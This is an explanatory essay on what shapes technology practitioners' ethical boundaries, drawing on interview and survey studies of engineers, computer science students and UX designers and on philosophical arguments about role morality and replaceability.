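# How technology practitioners' ethical boundaries are shaped by their professional role, employer and personal values

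## What an ethical boundary is and what shapes it

Technology practitioners are people paid to design, build, test, manage or govern technology. They differ widely in what they will agree to work on. One engineer may accept a contract with a border agency that a colleague on the same team refuses, and some people stay with an employer for years and then resign over a single product. Researchers in human-computer interaction, software engineering and business ethics have studied these differences, mostly by asking practitioners about them. Their explanations draw on practitioners' personal values, the duties of their jobs and the organisations they work for.

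An ethical boundary is the point beyond which a person considers a task, product or employer ethically unacceptable. It differs from a preference, a legal limit and a company rule. Suppose an engineer named Ruth works for a firm that makes security cameras for shops, and her manager asks her to add face recognition so that the cameras can pick out people whom a shop has caught stealing before. Ruth may find the work tedious, but that is a preference, which a lighter workload or more money would probably overcome. The law may require shops to tell customers about the system. This legal limit applies whatever she thinks of it, and she might still refuse to build a system that complies. Her firm may have a policy of deleting face data after thirty days, which is a company rule that the firm can change without changing her mind. She has reached an ethical boundary only if she thinks that building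 the system would be wrong, and would still think so if the law and the policy allowed it and the pay were good.

In practice, people often treat legal and ethical boundaries as the same. Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, put ethical dilemmas to eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little human supervision. One product manager distinguished the two, saying, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." But most of the eleven rarely argued from ethical values, and instead argued from the law, company policy or ordinary business practice. Some practitioners seem to place their own ethical boundary at the limit of the law.

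### Values, role and setting

Personal values are what a person considers important apart from their job, including religious, political and moral convictions. Some of these values have no bearing on ethics. *Charting the Moral Universe* (Prock, Bertini and Correll, 2026), an interview study of 20 experts in data visualisation, gives the example of a designer who values working in a favourite colour, which does not make the designer more virtuous.

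A professional role consists of a job's tasks, duties and authority, and what other people expect of whoever holds it. A role obligation is a duty that a person has because of their position. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, quotes the philosopher Michael Hardimon's stricter definition of a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role, whose content depends on what the role is for and whose force comes from the role itself. Ruth, for example, must test her code before release because she is the engineer on the project, while a neighbour who is just as honest and capable has no such duty. Professional codes of ethics set out some of these duties.

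The organisational setting is the employer's purpose, incentives, hierarchy, rules and culture. The philosopher Collins uses the word "organisation" only for bodies of more than 150 people with rules, a chain of command and a collective way of making decisions. But a ten-person start-up also has an organisational setting, though its rules may be unwritten. Sociologists say that organisations of the same kind tend to share an institutional logic, a set of purposes and rules that makes some ways of acting seem natural.

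We can see what each source contributes by starting with a simple version of Ruth's case. Ruth writes software for a firm that sells to small shopkeepers, and she thinks shops may reasonably try to catch thieves. She will build the feature if a member of staff checks each match before approaching anyone, but she would refuse to build a version that locked the door automatically.

In another version of this example, Ruth has the same job at the same firm but different values. She grew up in a religious minority, and the police used to photograph her family outside their place of worship, so she will not build face matching of any kind.

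Suppose Ruth has her first set of values again but is now the firm's privacy reviewer, and no product ships without her signature. As an engineer she could assume that somebody else had checked whether shoppers knew about the cameras. Checking is now her job, and she refuses to sign until the shops put up notices. A role can also move the boundary outwards. If Ruth were a contractor hired for two weeks to make the matching run faster, she might never ask where the cameras were going.

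The effect of the setting is harder to isolate. If the firm pays a bonus for each camera sold, and the last engineer who objected to a product was soon moved to a worse team, Ruth will probably build more than she did before, but her boundary may not have moved. She may still think the automatic lock is wrong and build it because refusing could lose her the bonus or her place on the team. Or she may stop noticing the problem. One of the people whom Prock and colleagues interviewed described small doubts that "might get squelched" when they arise close to a deadline. Another said they would never tell people to turn down work they needed to put food on the table. An employer can therefore affect both what people see as wrong and how free they feel to act on it, and an outsider who watches only their behaviour will have trouble telling which has changed.

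The sources can also conflict. Suppose Ruth's written task as reviewer is to check products against the law, and the face recognition passes. Her role obliges her to sign, but her values count against it. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, reports a real conflict of this kind. Francine, who worked on user experience at a large business-software company, told Wong in 2018 that she and some co-workers had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at international borders. The client wanted help with its installation of the company's software. She and a colleague drafted a letter saying that the work violated their personal values. Her immediate manager seemed supportive, but a chief officer answered, as she remembered it, "do your job", and added that an exemption would let anyone stop work over personal values. The company then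 hired an outside contractor to do the task, which accommodated her boundary without changing what the company sold or to whom. Francine was glad to be spared the work but frustrated that the client still got help.

### Whether a job can make a wrong act right

In that reply, the officer assumes that a job can determine what its holder ought to do. Philosophers who study role morality ask whether a role can permit, or even require, an act that would otherwise be wrong.

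Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, argues that it can, and his clearest case concerns a regulator. In November 2007 the nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, closed for maintenance, and inspectors found that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety commission, kept it shut. The reactor was one of a handful in the world that made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. Ministers pressed Keen to reopen it, but she replied that her commission had no authority to consider isotopes. Parliament then passed an emergency law to restart the reactor, and the government dismissed her. Russell grants for the sake of argument that Parliament weighed the risks correctly and that reopening was the better course, but he still holds that Keen was right to refuse.

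Russell explains this with a distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A first-order reason counts for or against an act, while a second-order reason is a reason to leave certain first-order reasons out of the decision. Russell claims that a legitimate role supplies second-order reasons. The patients' need was a strong reason to reopen the reactor, but Keen's office required her to set it aside, because independent safety regulation loses its point if the regulator weighs every consideration. A role does not exclude all first-order reasons, however. In Raz's example, a soldier ordered to take a tradesman's van should obey even if he thinks the order mistaken, but he should refuse an order to torture the tradesman, because the duty to obey never covered that. Some roles also permit people to set reasons aside without requiring them to. On Russell's account, a tobacco lobbyist may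 set aside the harm that smoking does but does not have to, so other people can fairly blame him for how he uses that freedom.

Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, takes the opposite view: roles ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" for what morality otherwise forbids. He imagines a country called Badland, where everybody deceives and harms everybody else for private gain. In neighbouring Roland the same people suffer the same harms, but each inhabitant inflicts them on behalf of a client, as a faithful professional, and takes pride in doing so. He argues that a promise to the client does not justify the harm, because a promise to wrong someone has no moral force, as the case of a contract killer shows. Renaming the act does not justify it either. A lawyer who deliberately causes a belief she knows to be false is still deceiving someone, even if she calls it zealous advocacy.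 Nor is it enough that the system as a whole does good, because an institution can be right to allow an act that is wrong for the person who performs it. Applbaum thinks the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway may well be true but justifies very little.

The two positions are closer than they look, since Russell accepts that some reasons get through every sensible filter and Applbaum's claim holds only "ordinarily". They disagree about whether the reasons a role requires its holder to ignore still bind that person. Russell seems to have the better argument about Keen, but Parliament was ready and able to weigh what she left out, and Russell says he might judge the matter differently if it had not been. Ruth the reviewer is in a comparable position only if a legislature or regulator has actually considered face recognition in shops. Ruth the engineer has a weaker defence. Her manager's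 instruction may properly settle which feature she builds first, but even on Russell's theory it is much less clear that it can justify disregarding the shoppers when nobody else in the chain has the job of thinking about them.

### How researchers gather the evidence

Most of the evidence on how far a role governs someone's judgement comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. Prock and colleagues looked for people with prominent ethical work or long experience, asked each of them who else to approach, and held hour-long video interviews. They asked, for example, about a project that had fallen short of the person's ethical standards and about how the person had resolved a dilemma. They then coded the transcripts, labelling passages by topic. Pairs of researchers coded six transcripts and discussed their disagreements,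 then a single researcher coded each of the other fourteen. They arrived at a list of 68 values from 1,185 marked passages.

Some teams supplement interviews with a survey, which reaches more people but gives less detail about each. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, stopped when further interviews seemed unlikely to add anything new, and then collected 51 questionnaires on the same themes. Roberts and Zarrin set out to extend a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which had found that AI practitioners rated values such as privacy and safety as less important overall than the American public did. Respondents to the 2022 survey had picked points on a scale, so their answers did not show their reasoning.

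All of this evidence has serious weaknesses. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of security and privacy researchers, lists several of its own. People who volunteer to talk about ethics are probably more concerned about it than their colleagues, they may give answers that make them look good, and the number who express an opinion doesn't show how common it is in the profession. If eight of ten interviewees have refused a task, the interviews show that refusal happens and what it involves, but not that 80 per cent of practitioners refuse. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at one software organisation, the interviewer was a fellow employee, which may have influenced what people said about company policy.

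Coding interview answers also leaves room for judgement. Roberts and Zarrin sorted their interviewees' reasoning into customer-centred, design-centred and ethics-centred types. They quote an engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning, but elsewhere describe the same manager as consistently customer-focused. A customer-focused person can give an occasional design-centred answer, but another reader might have classified the manager differently.

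Hindsight is another problem, because a person who describes an old dilemma knows how it ended and can easily remember a firmer line than the one they held at the time. Invented scenarios avoid this, but they record what people say they would do, not what they did. One of Roberts and Zarrin's scenarios comes close to the experiment with Ruth. It concerns purchasing software that steers orders towards suppliers with lower emissions, and each interviewee answered first as an employee, then as an executive and finally as a citizen. But the question changed along with the role. The employee was asked how to handle a complaint, the executive what the default setting should be, and the citizen who ought to promote sustainability at all, so the effect of the role alone cannot be determined from the answers.

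### The problem of selection

Suppose a researcher interviews everyone at Ruth's firm and finds them comfortable with face recognition. The firm may have made them so, or people who dislike surveillance may never have applied, or may have joined and then left. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that people are drawn to organisations that suit them, that organisations pick people who fit, and that those who do not fit leave. A single round of interviews cannot distinguish this process from a change of mind on the job, so researchers have to measure people's values when they arrive and again later.

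*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues) followed police recruits in England. In their second week of training, the recruits already valued conformity and power more, and independence less, than British people of the same age. Nine months later, after some experience of real police work, their values had not moved further in that direction. This suggests that people with these values enter the police, rather than acquiring them on the job, although only 39 recruits completed both rounds, too few to reveal a small change. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) also finds selection, based on ethics. People who are more willing to act immorally end up more often in firms and industries that others regard as immoral, and such work pays more.

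Other studies, however, suggest that work changes people's values. Mulla and Krishnan (2022), in *Impact of employment on newcomer's values*, surveyed more than 200 newly hired engineers at a company in India within three days of their arrival and again after a month of classroom training. The engineers had come to care more about power and pleasure and less about the welfare of people in general. The shifts were modest, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much they were due to the company rather than to a first salary. *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values*, which followed people over time, found little sign that values predicted who took jobs in public schools, but found that people's values shifted towards pay and job security after they started work.

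Selection and changes in values probably both occur, in proportions that vary with the job. Mulla and Krishnan also followed 160 recruits at a bank, of whom 83 remained after eighteen months. When they arrived, the recruits who later quit valued novelty and independence more, and conformity and tradition less, than those who stayed. A researcher who interviewed only the 83 would have found a more conventional workforce than the one the bank had hired, even if nobody's values had changed.

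## Computer science students choosing employers

Selection begins when people decide where to apply. Students looking for their first full-time job have had little time to absorb any firm's habits, so their choices come close to showing their ethical boundaries before an employer has shaped them. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Ninety were in their fourth year or had just graduated, and 39 were earlier in their degrees. Almost all came from universities that taught some computing ethics.

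### How the survey worked

The researchers wanted to compare what students said they valued with what they had done. They told respondents that the survey was a study of job-search preferences and put the innocuous questions first. Respondents ranked six considerations (pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture, ethical concerns and professional development) and could add one of their own. They then ticked the large technology companies they had applied to.

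Respondents then considered five issues: military use of their work, exploitative working conditions, damage to the environment, invasion of privacy and harm to mental health. For each issue, they chose one of four statements, the first being that it did not concern them. A "slight concern" meant that they would not apply to teams directly involved, and a "concern" meant that they would also avoid teams that might contribute indirectly. A "strong concern" meant that they would not apply to the company at all. The answers indicate both how much respondents care and where they draw the line. Respondents also chose the statement they thought best described most job-seeking computer science graduates.

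Some respondents had applied to a company with links to an issue that concerned them. The researchers showed them examples of the links, such as the cloud services that Amazon and Microsoft provide to the US military. The researchers asked whether they had known about the links, whether the information changed their opinion of applying, and why.

This last step is flawed because the researchers put these questions to anyone with even a slight concern, and a student who chose "slight concern" had already agreed that they would still apply to other teams at such a company. The list of companies also included subsidiaries, so a student who had applied only to Audible, Amazon's audiobook business, could still have faced questions about Amazon's military contracts. Applying contradicts a person's answers only if they had a strong concern, and even then they may not have known about the company's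 conduct. Of the twelve fourth-years and recent graduates who said whether they had known about the military links, six had known of none.

### Where respondents drew the line

The 129 respondents ranked six considerations, with 1 as the most important. Pay had an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

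A student who ranks ethics low may still have an ethical boundary. Someone choosing between several acceptable employers may think mainly about pay, yet never consider an arms manufacturer. The answers on particular issues are more informative. The table below gives the percentage who chose each answer, among fourth-years and recent graduates only.

| Issue (number who answered) | No concern | Slight concern: avoid teams directly involved | Concern: avoid teams that may contribute indirectly | Strong concern: avoid the company |
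|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use (80) | 48 | 23 | 18 | 13 |
| Exploitative conditions (76) | 17 | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Environment (75) | 21 | 45 | 24 | 9 |
| Privacy (73) | 22 | 36 | 21 | 22 |
| Mental health (73) | 26 | 34 | 16 | 23 |

Respondents were least concerned about military work, an issue over which some employees of AI companies have resigned. Among men, 58% had no concern about it, compared with 30% of everyone else. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that teaching may partly explain the low concern, since an earlier review of computing ethics syllabuses found that none covered military uses, while just over half covered privacy. On every issue, most respondents with some concern ruled out certain teams rather than the whole company.

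On privacy, 22% of the 73 respondents were strongly concerned themselves, but only 1% thought that "strong concern" best described most graduates. The researchers take gaps like this as a sign that students underestimate how much their peers care, but a respondent who knew the exact results would also have picked a milder answer for most graduates, because strong concern about privacy was a minority position. The environment is a better example, since only 21% had no concern about it, yet 37% thought that most graduates had none. A student who believes that nobody else minds may be slower to object at work, though the survey did not test this.

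These are small numbers of volunteers and, as with interviews, concern in the wider group may be lower.

### Why they applied anyway

Only 55% of respondents who had a concern and had applied to a company linked to it said they were now less likely to apply there. Respondents' written explanations are more revealing than this figure, because people can apply to the same company for very different reasons.

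Many students wrote about needing a job. One would take an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless", and another was desperate for some experience before graduating. Canadians wrote about this need more often than Americans did, at a time when youth unemployment in Canada was 14.5%. Researchers use the word "precarity" for dependence on a job for income, health cover or the right to stay in a country. Precarity can lead people to act against ethical boundaries they still hold.

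Students who cite pay or prestige, by contrast, usually have other options. Americans gave these reasons more often. One said that applying depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Others said that a famous name on a CV would help them for years. Sarder and Fiesler (2022), in *Entering the Techlash*, had already found this trade-off in interviews with twelve students about to graduate from the University of Colorado Boulder. The researchers did not reveal their interest in ethics beforehand and began by asking what the students wanted from a job. Many said they valued ethics highly, but almost all would overlook most ethical problems for a high enough salary, and some seemed surprised to hear themselves say so. One recognised the "hypocrisy of accepting a job at Facebook for $400,000 a year" and planned to do it for a couple of years and then retire. Only one student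 mentioned student debt. Students in the later survey sound more desperate, but the job market, the country or the anonymity of written answers could each explain that.

Respondents who worried about military work often cited their distance from it as a justification. One wrote that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying, but would affect whether they accepted an offer. (The survey recorded applications, which take little effort, and not which jobs people took.) The Colorado students also talked about harming people "directly" and "indirectly", and one refused to "directly build something that would cause a human to lose a life". How far distance excuses someone depends on the work they do. A programmer on an audiobook app adds almost nothing to a military contract, but an engineer who keeps the company's shared data centres running may support both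 the military and the app.

Others placed the responsibility on managers, on legislators, who they thought should pass a law, or on users. One respondent wrote about products that harm mental health, "People need more self control." Some thought no employer was blameless, because any company that grows large enough ends up doing something unethical. Students worried about exploitative conditions doubted that they could find work if they ruled out every company that had them. It may be roughly true that all of the largest companies have some fault, but some have worse faults than others, and a student can still choose between them.

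A few respondents approved of the work and saw nothing to excuse. One wrote, "It would be an honor to serve my country through my work." Another called spying a patriotic duty but considered spying on Americans unacceptable. These students also have ethical boundaries, but theirs protect different people. Some might well decline to join a company that refused to work with the military.

### Moral disengagement

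Abdalla and colleagues sorted the reasons respondents gave for their level of concern into categories. The most common was moral disengagement, at 18% of respondents. Moral disengagement is reasoning that lets people act against their own standards without feeling guilty. The psychologist Albert Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that people adopt standards of right and wrong and expect to condemn themselves if they break them. This expectation usually restrains them, but only when they see their actions as a breach.

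People can avoid seeing it in several ways. They can claim a worthy purpose for the act, give it a gentler name, or compare it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They can play down the harm, or blame and dehumanise the people who suffer it. Bandura gives the example of a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by strapping the prisoners' legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. "I wasn't the executioner." At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but he came to see them as just another job.

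Several of the students' explanations resemble these. A respondent who dismissed surveillance because they had nothing to hide was playing down the harm, and the one who hoped for legislation was passing responsibility to lawmakers. Telling users to control themselves blames the people who are harmed.

Calling these answers moral disengagement assumes that the students share the researchers' standards, because Bandura describes people disengaging from standards they hold themselves. The respondent who said they had nothing to hide was explaining why surveillance did not trouble them much, and may never have thought it wrong. Abdalla and colleagues reply that answers like this show a poor understanding of what surveillance does to people. Even if so, misjudging a harm is different from evading one's own conscience. The student who thinks military work is honourable is not evading their conscience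 either. The researchers partly accept this point. They discuss the patriotic respondents separately and concede that low concern about their five issues may only mean that students have other ethical priorities.

Moral disengagement is also a poor label for people who admit to what they are doing. One respondent wrote that more money meant "further compromised morals. Unfortunately". This person still holds the standard and feels guilty about expecting to break it. A clear case of moral disengagement would be a student who had ruled out every company that invades privacy, knowingly applied to one, and then explained why it did not count. The 18% figure does not separate such students from those who disagreed with the researchers. An interviewer could better distinguish them by asking whether they would accept the same excuse from a company that had harmed them.

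### "Someone else will do it"

Students commonly argued that the company would fill the job whether or not they applied. One expected it to hire a cheaper worker from India, who would do far worse work. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and it has more steps than people usually spell out:

1. If I turn this job down, the employer will hire someone else.
2. That person will do at least as much harm in the job as I would.
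3. So my taking the job will not increase the harm.
4. Taking a harmful job is wrong only if it increases the harm.
5. So it is not wrong for me to take this job.

Students seldom know whether the claims about hiring are true. If the replacement would do far worse work, as the respondent predicts, then it does matter who takes the job, though bad work could make a surveillance product either less effective or more dangerous. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) adds that comparing a candidate with one replacement is too simple. Whoever takes the job may leave another one empty, which someone else then fills, so the full effect of a refusal depends on the whole chain. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours qualified its own earlier use of the argument. It warned that nobody should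 be confident of having little impact without a detailed analysis of the job, and that a person who suits a position well is probably not easy to replace.

When many people refuse to work for an employer, they can affect it even if it eventually fills every vacancy. Schneider and colleagues found that immoral work pays more, which suggests that employers have to compensate people for their reluctance. Sarder and Fiesler quote Frances Haugen, the product manager who revealed what Facebook knew about its effects on users' mental health. She described a cycle in which the company struggled to hire and so understaffed its projects, which caused scandals that made hiring harder still. If she was right, a company can't count on replacing the people who refuse to work for it, but their refusal can also make its products worse. Some projects have ended after an engineer resigned, and others have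 continued.

A case in which the facts clearly favour taking the job helps test the moral claim in the fourth step. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented one for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist says that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

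A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, will tell George to take the job because his family will be better off and the weapons will develop more slowly. Consequentialism holds him as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams calls negative responsibility. So if he refuses, he shares responsibility for the other chemist's extra progress. A consequentialist may add that it would be self-indulgent of George to avoid weapons work at his children's expense. His likely guilt gives him little reason to refuse, because if taking the job really is best, the guilt rests on a mistake and it would be odd to let it decide the question.

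Williams thinks this answer is wrong because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which George has built his life. The consequentialist asks him to treat it as one satisfaction among many and to give it up as soon as another man's zeal changes the calculation. He would then be only "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and whatever decision produced the best total. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

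Williams accepts, however, that other considerations can outweigh integrity. He also imagines a traveller named Jim, who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but denies that the answer is as obvious as a utilitarian would find it. He offers no formula for deciding when the stakes are high enough. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what Williams's objection to utilitarianism is, as Nikhil Venkatesh observes in a doctoral thesis that defends utilitarianism against it.

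In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill accepts what Williams says about George but thinks few people are in George's position, because some have no deep commitment against the work and others have one that rests on a mistake. He imagines a graduate named Sophie, who cares about climate change and could earn more at a petrochemical company than anywhere else. If the person hired in her place would cause at least as much pollution, she makes nobody worse off by taking the job, and she makes some people better off by giving away much of her salary. MacAskill compares her with Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Marx's research. He thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by refusing.

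This defence hardly applies to the students in either study who wanted high pay, because Sophie takes the job to give the money away, while they mostly spoke of what the salary and the company's name would do for them. MacAskill also accepts that colleagues may corrupt an idealist into keeping the money, and he suggests that people make a public or legally binding promise to give.

The appeal to integrity protects only boundaries that people already have. A student who has ruled out every company with military contracts is in something like George's position. A student with no concern about military work has no such commitment to violate, so any reason to refuse the job must come from what the work does to other people. For most students, though, the replaceability argument fails before integrity needs to be considered, because, unlike George, they do not know who would take the job in their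 place or how that person would behave.

### What students expect of employers

The consequentialist case for George taking the job also depends on his being able to slow the research once he is inside. Few students expected to have that kind of influence. Of the twelve whom Sarder and Fiesler interviewed, only one talked about improving a company from within, and that student hoped to make it "slightly less evil". Another had an interview at Tesla, then read bad reviews of how it treated women and minorities and did not take a job there, reasoning that "I can't change anything as an intern". Someone else who felt equally powerless might accept the job and stop worrying about it.

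None of the twelve thought knowing about ethics would help them get hired, although most thought it would make them better at the job. One said that companies were really asking, "Can you just do what you're told better?" An employer can therefore influence people it has never met through their beliefs about what it wants, even if those beliefs are wrong.

Recruitment may also influence students' choices. Large technology companies recruit actively at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed fourth-year students and recent graduates, and found that 83% of those from these two universities had applied to at least one of the five big companies, compared with 40% of those from Queen's University, also in Ontario. But the groups contained only 27 and 15 people, and ambitious students may choose Toronto or Waterloo because those companies recruit there.

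## Designers working for employers and clients

User experience (UX) designers decide how people use a product, including what appears on each screen, which option comes first, and how many steps it takes to buy something or cancel. They also interview users and watch them try designs. They have more influence over products than the students in Colorado expected to have, but usually less than the managers and clients who pay for the work.

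Design raises ethical questions because a layout that helps people do what they want can also steer them towards what the company wants. Designers call an interface that tricks its users a dark pattern. One start-up that made planning software for marketers, with a free version and a paid one, wanted something close to this. The chief executive proposed to steer people who were trying the software towards functions they would probably like, and to wait until they were used to these functions before telling them that they cost extra. Someone who knew the price from the start might never have come to rely on them.

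Designers who care about users can still put business goals first. Chivukula, Brier and Gray (2018), in *UX designers' activation of stakeholder and user values*, interviewed student designers while they worked on a realistic task. The students were sensitive to users' values but often designed against them, because persuading users served the business's goals.

### Ethical mediation

Gray and Chivukula (2019), in *Ethical Mediation in UX Practice*, studied how working designers make these decisions. Two researchers observed each of three experienced designers for seven to ten hours, then interviewed each for at least an hour. They did not define ethics, because they wanted to learn what the designers themselves considered an ethical matter.

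They call the process they observed ethical mediation, in which a designer continually balances personal principles, the employer's practices and the demands of ethics. The demands of ethics are what a designer has learned, for instance through a degree or a professional society, about how designers ought to behave. Any of these can strengthen or restrict the others. A designer's principles may change how a firm works, or the firm's contracts may leave the designer no time to act on them. The scheme does not treat the professional role separately, although the three designers' jobs clearly affected what they did.

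James (a pseudonym, like the other names in these studies) led a team of more than six designers at the agency the start-up had hired. He had worked in UX for about eleven years. He read psychology and biology to understand how products affect people's behaviour, and drew on it when he criticised designs. He thought clients were paying for his professional judgement, and disliked those who simply ordered a certain amount of design by a certain date.

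The practices at James's agency mostly supported these principles. The agency avoided "fear based persuasion" and turned down smoking campaigns and political work. James explained these rules to the younger designers, and every Wednesday the team analysed other companies' designs and discussed the reasons behind them. He was also senior enough to raise a problem with a client directly, which a new designer might have found harder.

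The start-up's project tested all this, since the agency had agreed to help turn free users into paying ones. Many of the team's first ideas were fairly harmless, such as letting users share templates or download their plans. James then followed the chief executive's idea to its logical conclusion and suggested making some functions, perhaps the calendar, "a pain". He went on to call the business model unsustainable and "dangerous" to users, and asked why anybody would pay $40 just to look at other people's plans. He decided to meet with the client about pricing.

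James objected to the price more than to the method. He was comfortable with "taking something away from somebody" as long as it did not cost them "an arm and a leg". A stricter designer would have objected to hiding even a low price, because people cannot weigh a price they do not know about. Gray and Chivukula followed the project only until James decided to call the meeting, so their study does not show whether the client respected his limit.

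John, a strategist and designer who worked remotely for another agency, came across a more obvious problem and did less about it. He was working on the chat function of a recruitment website when his team found that the company could read what candidates typed before they pressed "submit", and had not disclosed this. John was uncomfortable and frustrated, and called it "gray territory". But his agency sold its clients a fixed amount of time at a fixed price, and the contract did not cover that part of the service, so he left it alone. The agency also hired consultants to check that its work was ethical, which made it easier for him to treat ethics as somebody else's job.

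John was wary of projects that took advantage of minorities or poor people, and he used his position as a strategist to get the agency to turn down work that failed certain ethical criteria. Once the agency had signed a contract, though, he considered himself responsible only for the problems the contract covered.

Martha designed software that companies use to configure their networks. Product managers gave her team a set of features chosen by cost-benefit analysis, and she concentrated on making them simple to use. Gray and Chivukula conclude that her employer's practices almost completely absorbed her own. Their evidence hardly supports this. Network setup screens probably give a designer fewer opportunities to mislead people than a recruitment site does, so Martha may have raised no objections because she had little to object to.

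### Five dimensions of UX work

Chivukula, Watkins and colleagues (2020) interviewed eleven UX practitioners in North America, including managers and researchers, for *Dimensions of UX Practice that Shape Ethical Awareness*. Three of the practitioners match John, James and Martha so closely in education, experience and job that they are probably the same people under new names. Chivukula and colleagues acknowledge that their data partly overlap with an earlier study, so the interviews add to the 2019 findings but do not independently confirm them.

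The designer who resembles Martha said that she disliked agency work because she lacked full control of her designs, and that she looked for and found more control in her next job. This makes it harder to believe that her employer's judgement had replaced her own.

The researchers used the eleven interviews to identify five dimensions of UX work that affect whether practitioners notice an ethical problem and what they do about it. One is design's standing within the company. Andy, a design manager, ranked it near the bottom. The business and engineering departments decided what to build, and his team had to compromise when those departments' goals conflicted with users' needs.

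Such conflicts, and the bargaining they lead to, are another dimension. Cathy, a designer for a clothing retailer, had argued with a marketing team that saw any possible fall in sales as a crisis. The marketing team got its way, and she came to think "it's not worth my energy anymore". She had stopped defending her ethical boundary, though the boundary itself may not have changed.

Most of the practitioners put great trust in user research as a design method and seemed to assume that a company which studied its users and acted on the findings would treat them better. But James's client also planned to research its users, through a one-month trial, and to use the findings to choose which functions to charge for. A company can use what it learns about people's wants either to help them or to exploit them.

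The last two dimensions are education and "futuring", which means imagining what a product might lead to. Many practitioners felt that they already knew enough about ethics and that managers and business owners needed the teaching. This view is comfortable for designers, though Andy's and Cathy's experience gives it some support. In one example of futuring, a product manager worried that customers could use her company's software to build web forms, gather information about people and use it against them. Her company had no control over this after the sale.

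Rank seemed to affect what people could do about their concerns. Chivukula and colleagues report that managers and strategists at agencies had more authority to force through decisions they thought were right, while designers and researchers mostly tried to persuade others, with limited success. This looks like an effect of the professional role, though agencies may also promote the people most willing to press their views. People with authority did not always see themselves as moral leaders. The manager who resembles James thought it nonsense that designers were a company's guardians of morality, and said they were no more moral than people in sales or marketing.

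### Consultancies and their clients

A designer at a consultancy has to deal with a client's aims as well as an employer's, and the client changes every few months. Dindler, Krogh and colleagues (2022), in *Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice*, interviewed eleven practitioners at Danish consultancies with fewer than a hundred employees. The researchers asked them to bring examples of projects in which ethics had been prominent.

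The practitioners distinguished their personal ethics from those of the consultancy and the client. Personal ethics included religious beliefs, concern for the environment and being a decent person. Managers largely determined the consultancy's position by deciding which clients to accept. Several practitioners said they would never work for certain industries, usually tobacco and weapons. Jennifer, a partner in her firm, described these as easy cases. David said that rebranding a tobacco company would be "professionally a super exciting task", but he ruled it out on ethical grounds because he did not want to encourage more people to smoke.

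Other clients were harder to judge. Mary's consultancy had worked for a betting firm. Her colleagues hesitated because their work might make people addicted, but they also wanted to make betting more sociable and enjoyable. Avoiding addiction and making betting more enjoyable may well conflict, because people are likely to spend longer on a betting site they enjoy.

When a designer objected to a client the managers had accepted, the consultancy could take the designer off the project. Patricia recalled a vegetarian colleague who said, "I can't work on this project". The employer fully accepted this and kept the client. Francine's company also kept the border client she objected to, and did much the same for her, though less willingly.

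Not everyone felt able to ask. Robert described a designer whose client wants to maximise something the designer would rather not. He said the designer is there to do a job and "can't really spoil that", and that resisting would mean becoming an activist, which would probably have personal consequences. His view of what his role required was therefore stricter than Patricia's, although neither was describing a written rule. None of the eleven practitioners had a formal procedure for ethical problems at work. They talked to colleagues as problems came up, and one said it came down to "gut feeling".

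Dindler and colleagues found that the broadest ethical decisions came before a project or at its first meetings, when the consultancy chose the client and agreed on the purpose of the work. Later decisions concerned details of the product. Designers who join a project midway therefore inherit its most important choices, as John did with his contract. At some firms, managers asked employees what they thought of a doubtful client before accepting it. The researchers note that Danish workplaces tend to have flat hierarchies and involve employees in decisions, so designers in other countries may have less say.

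### Soft resistance

Designers who cannot refuse a client or overrule a manager can still try to persuade them. For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed twelve UX professionals at large technology companies and attended designer meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wong describes much of what they did as soft resistance, meaning that they promoted their own values within the employer's terms and tried to change what the company did while appearing to carry on with business as usual. Wong took the phrase from Dawn Nafus and Jamie Sherman, who had used it for people who track data about themselves.

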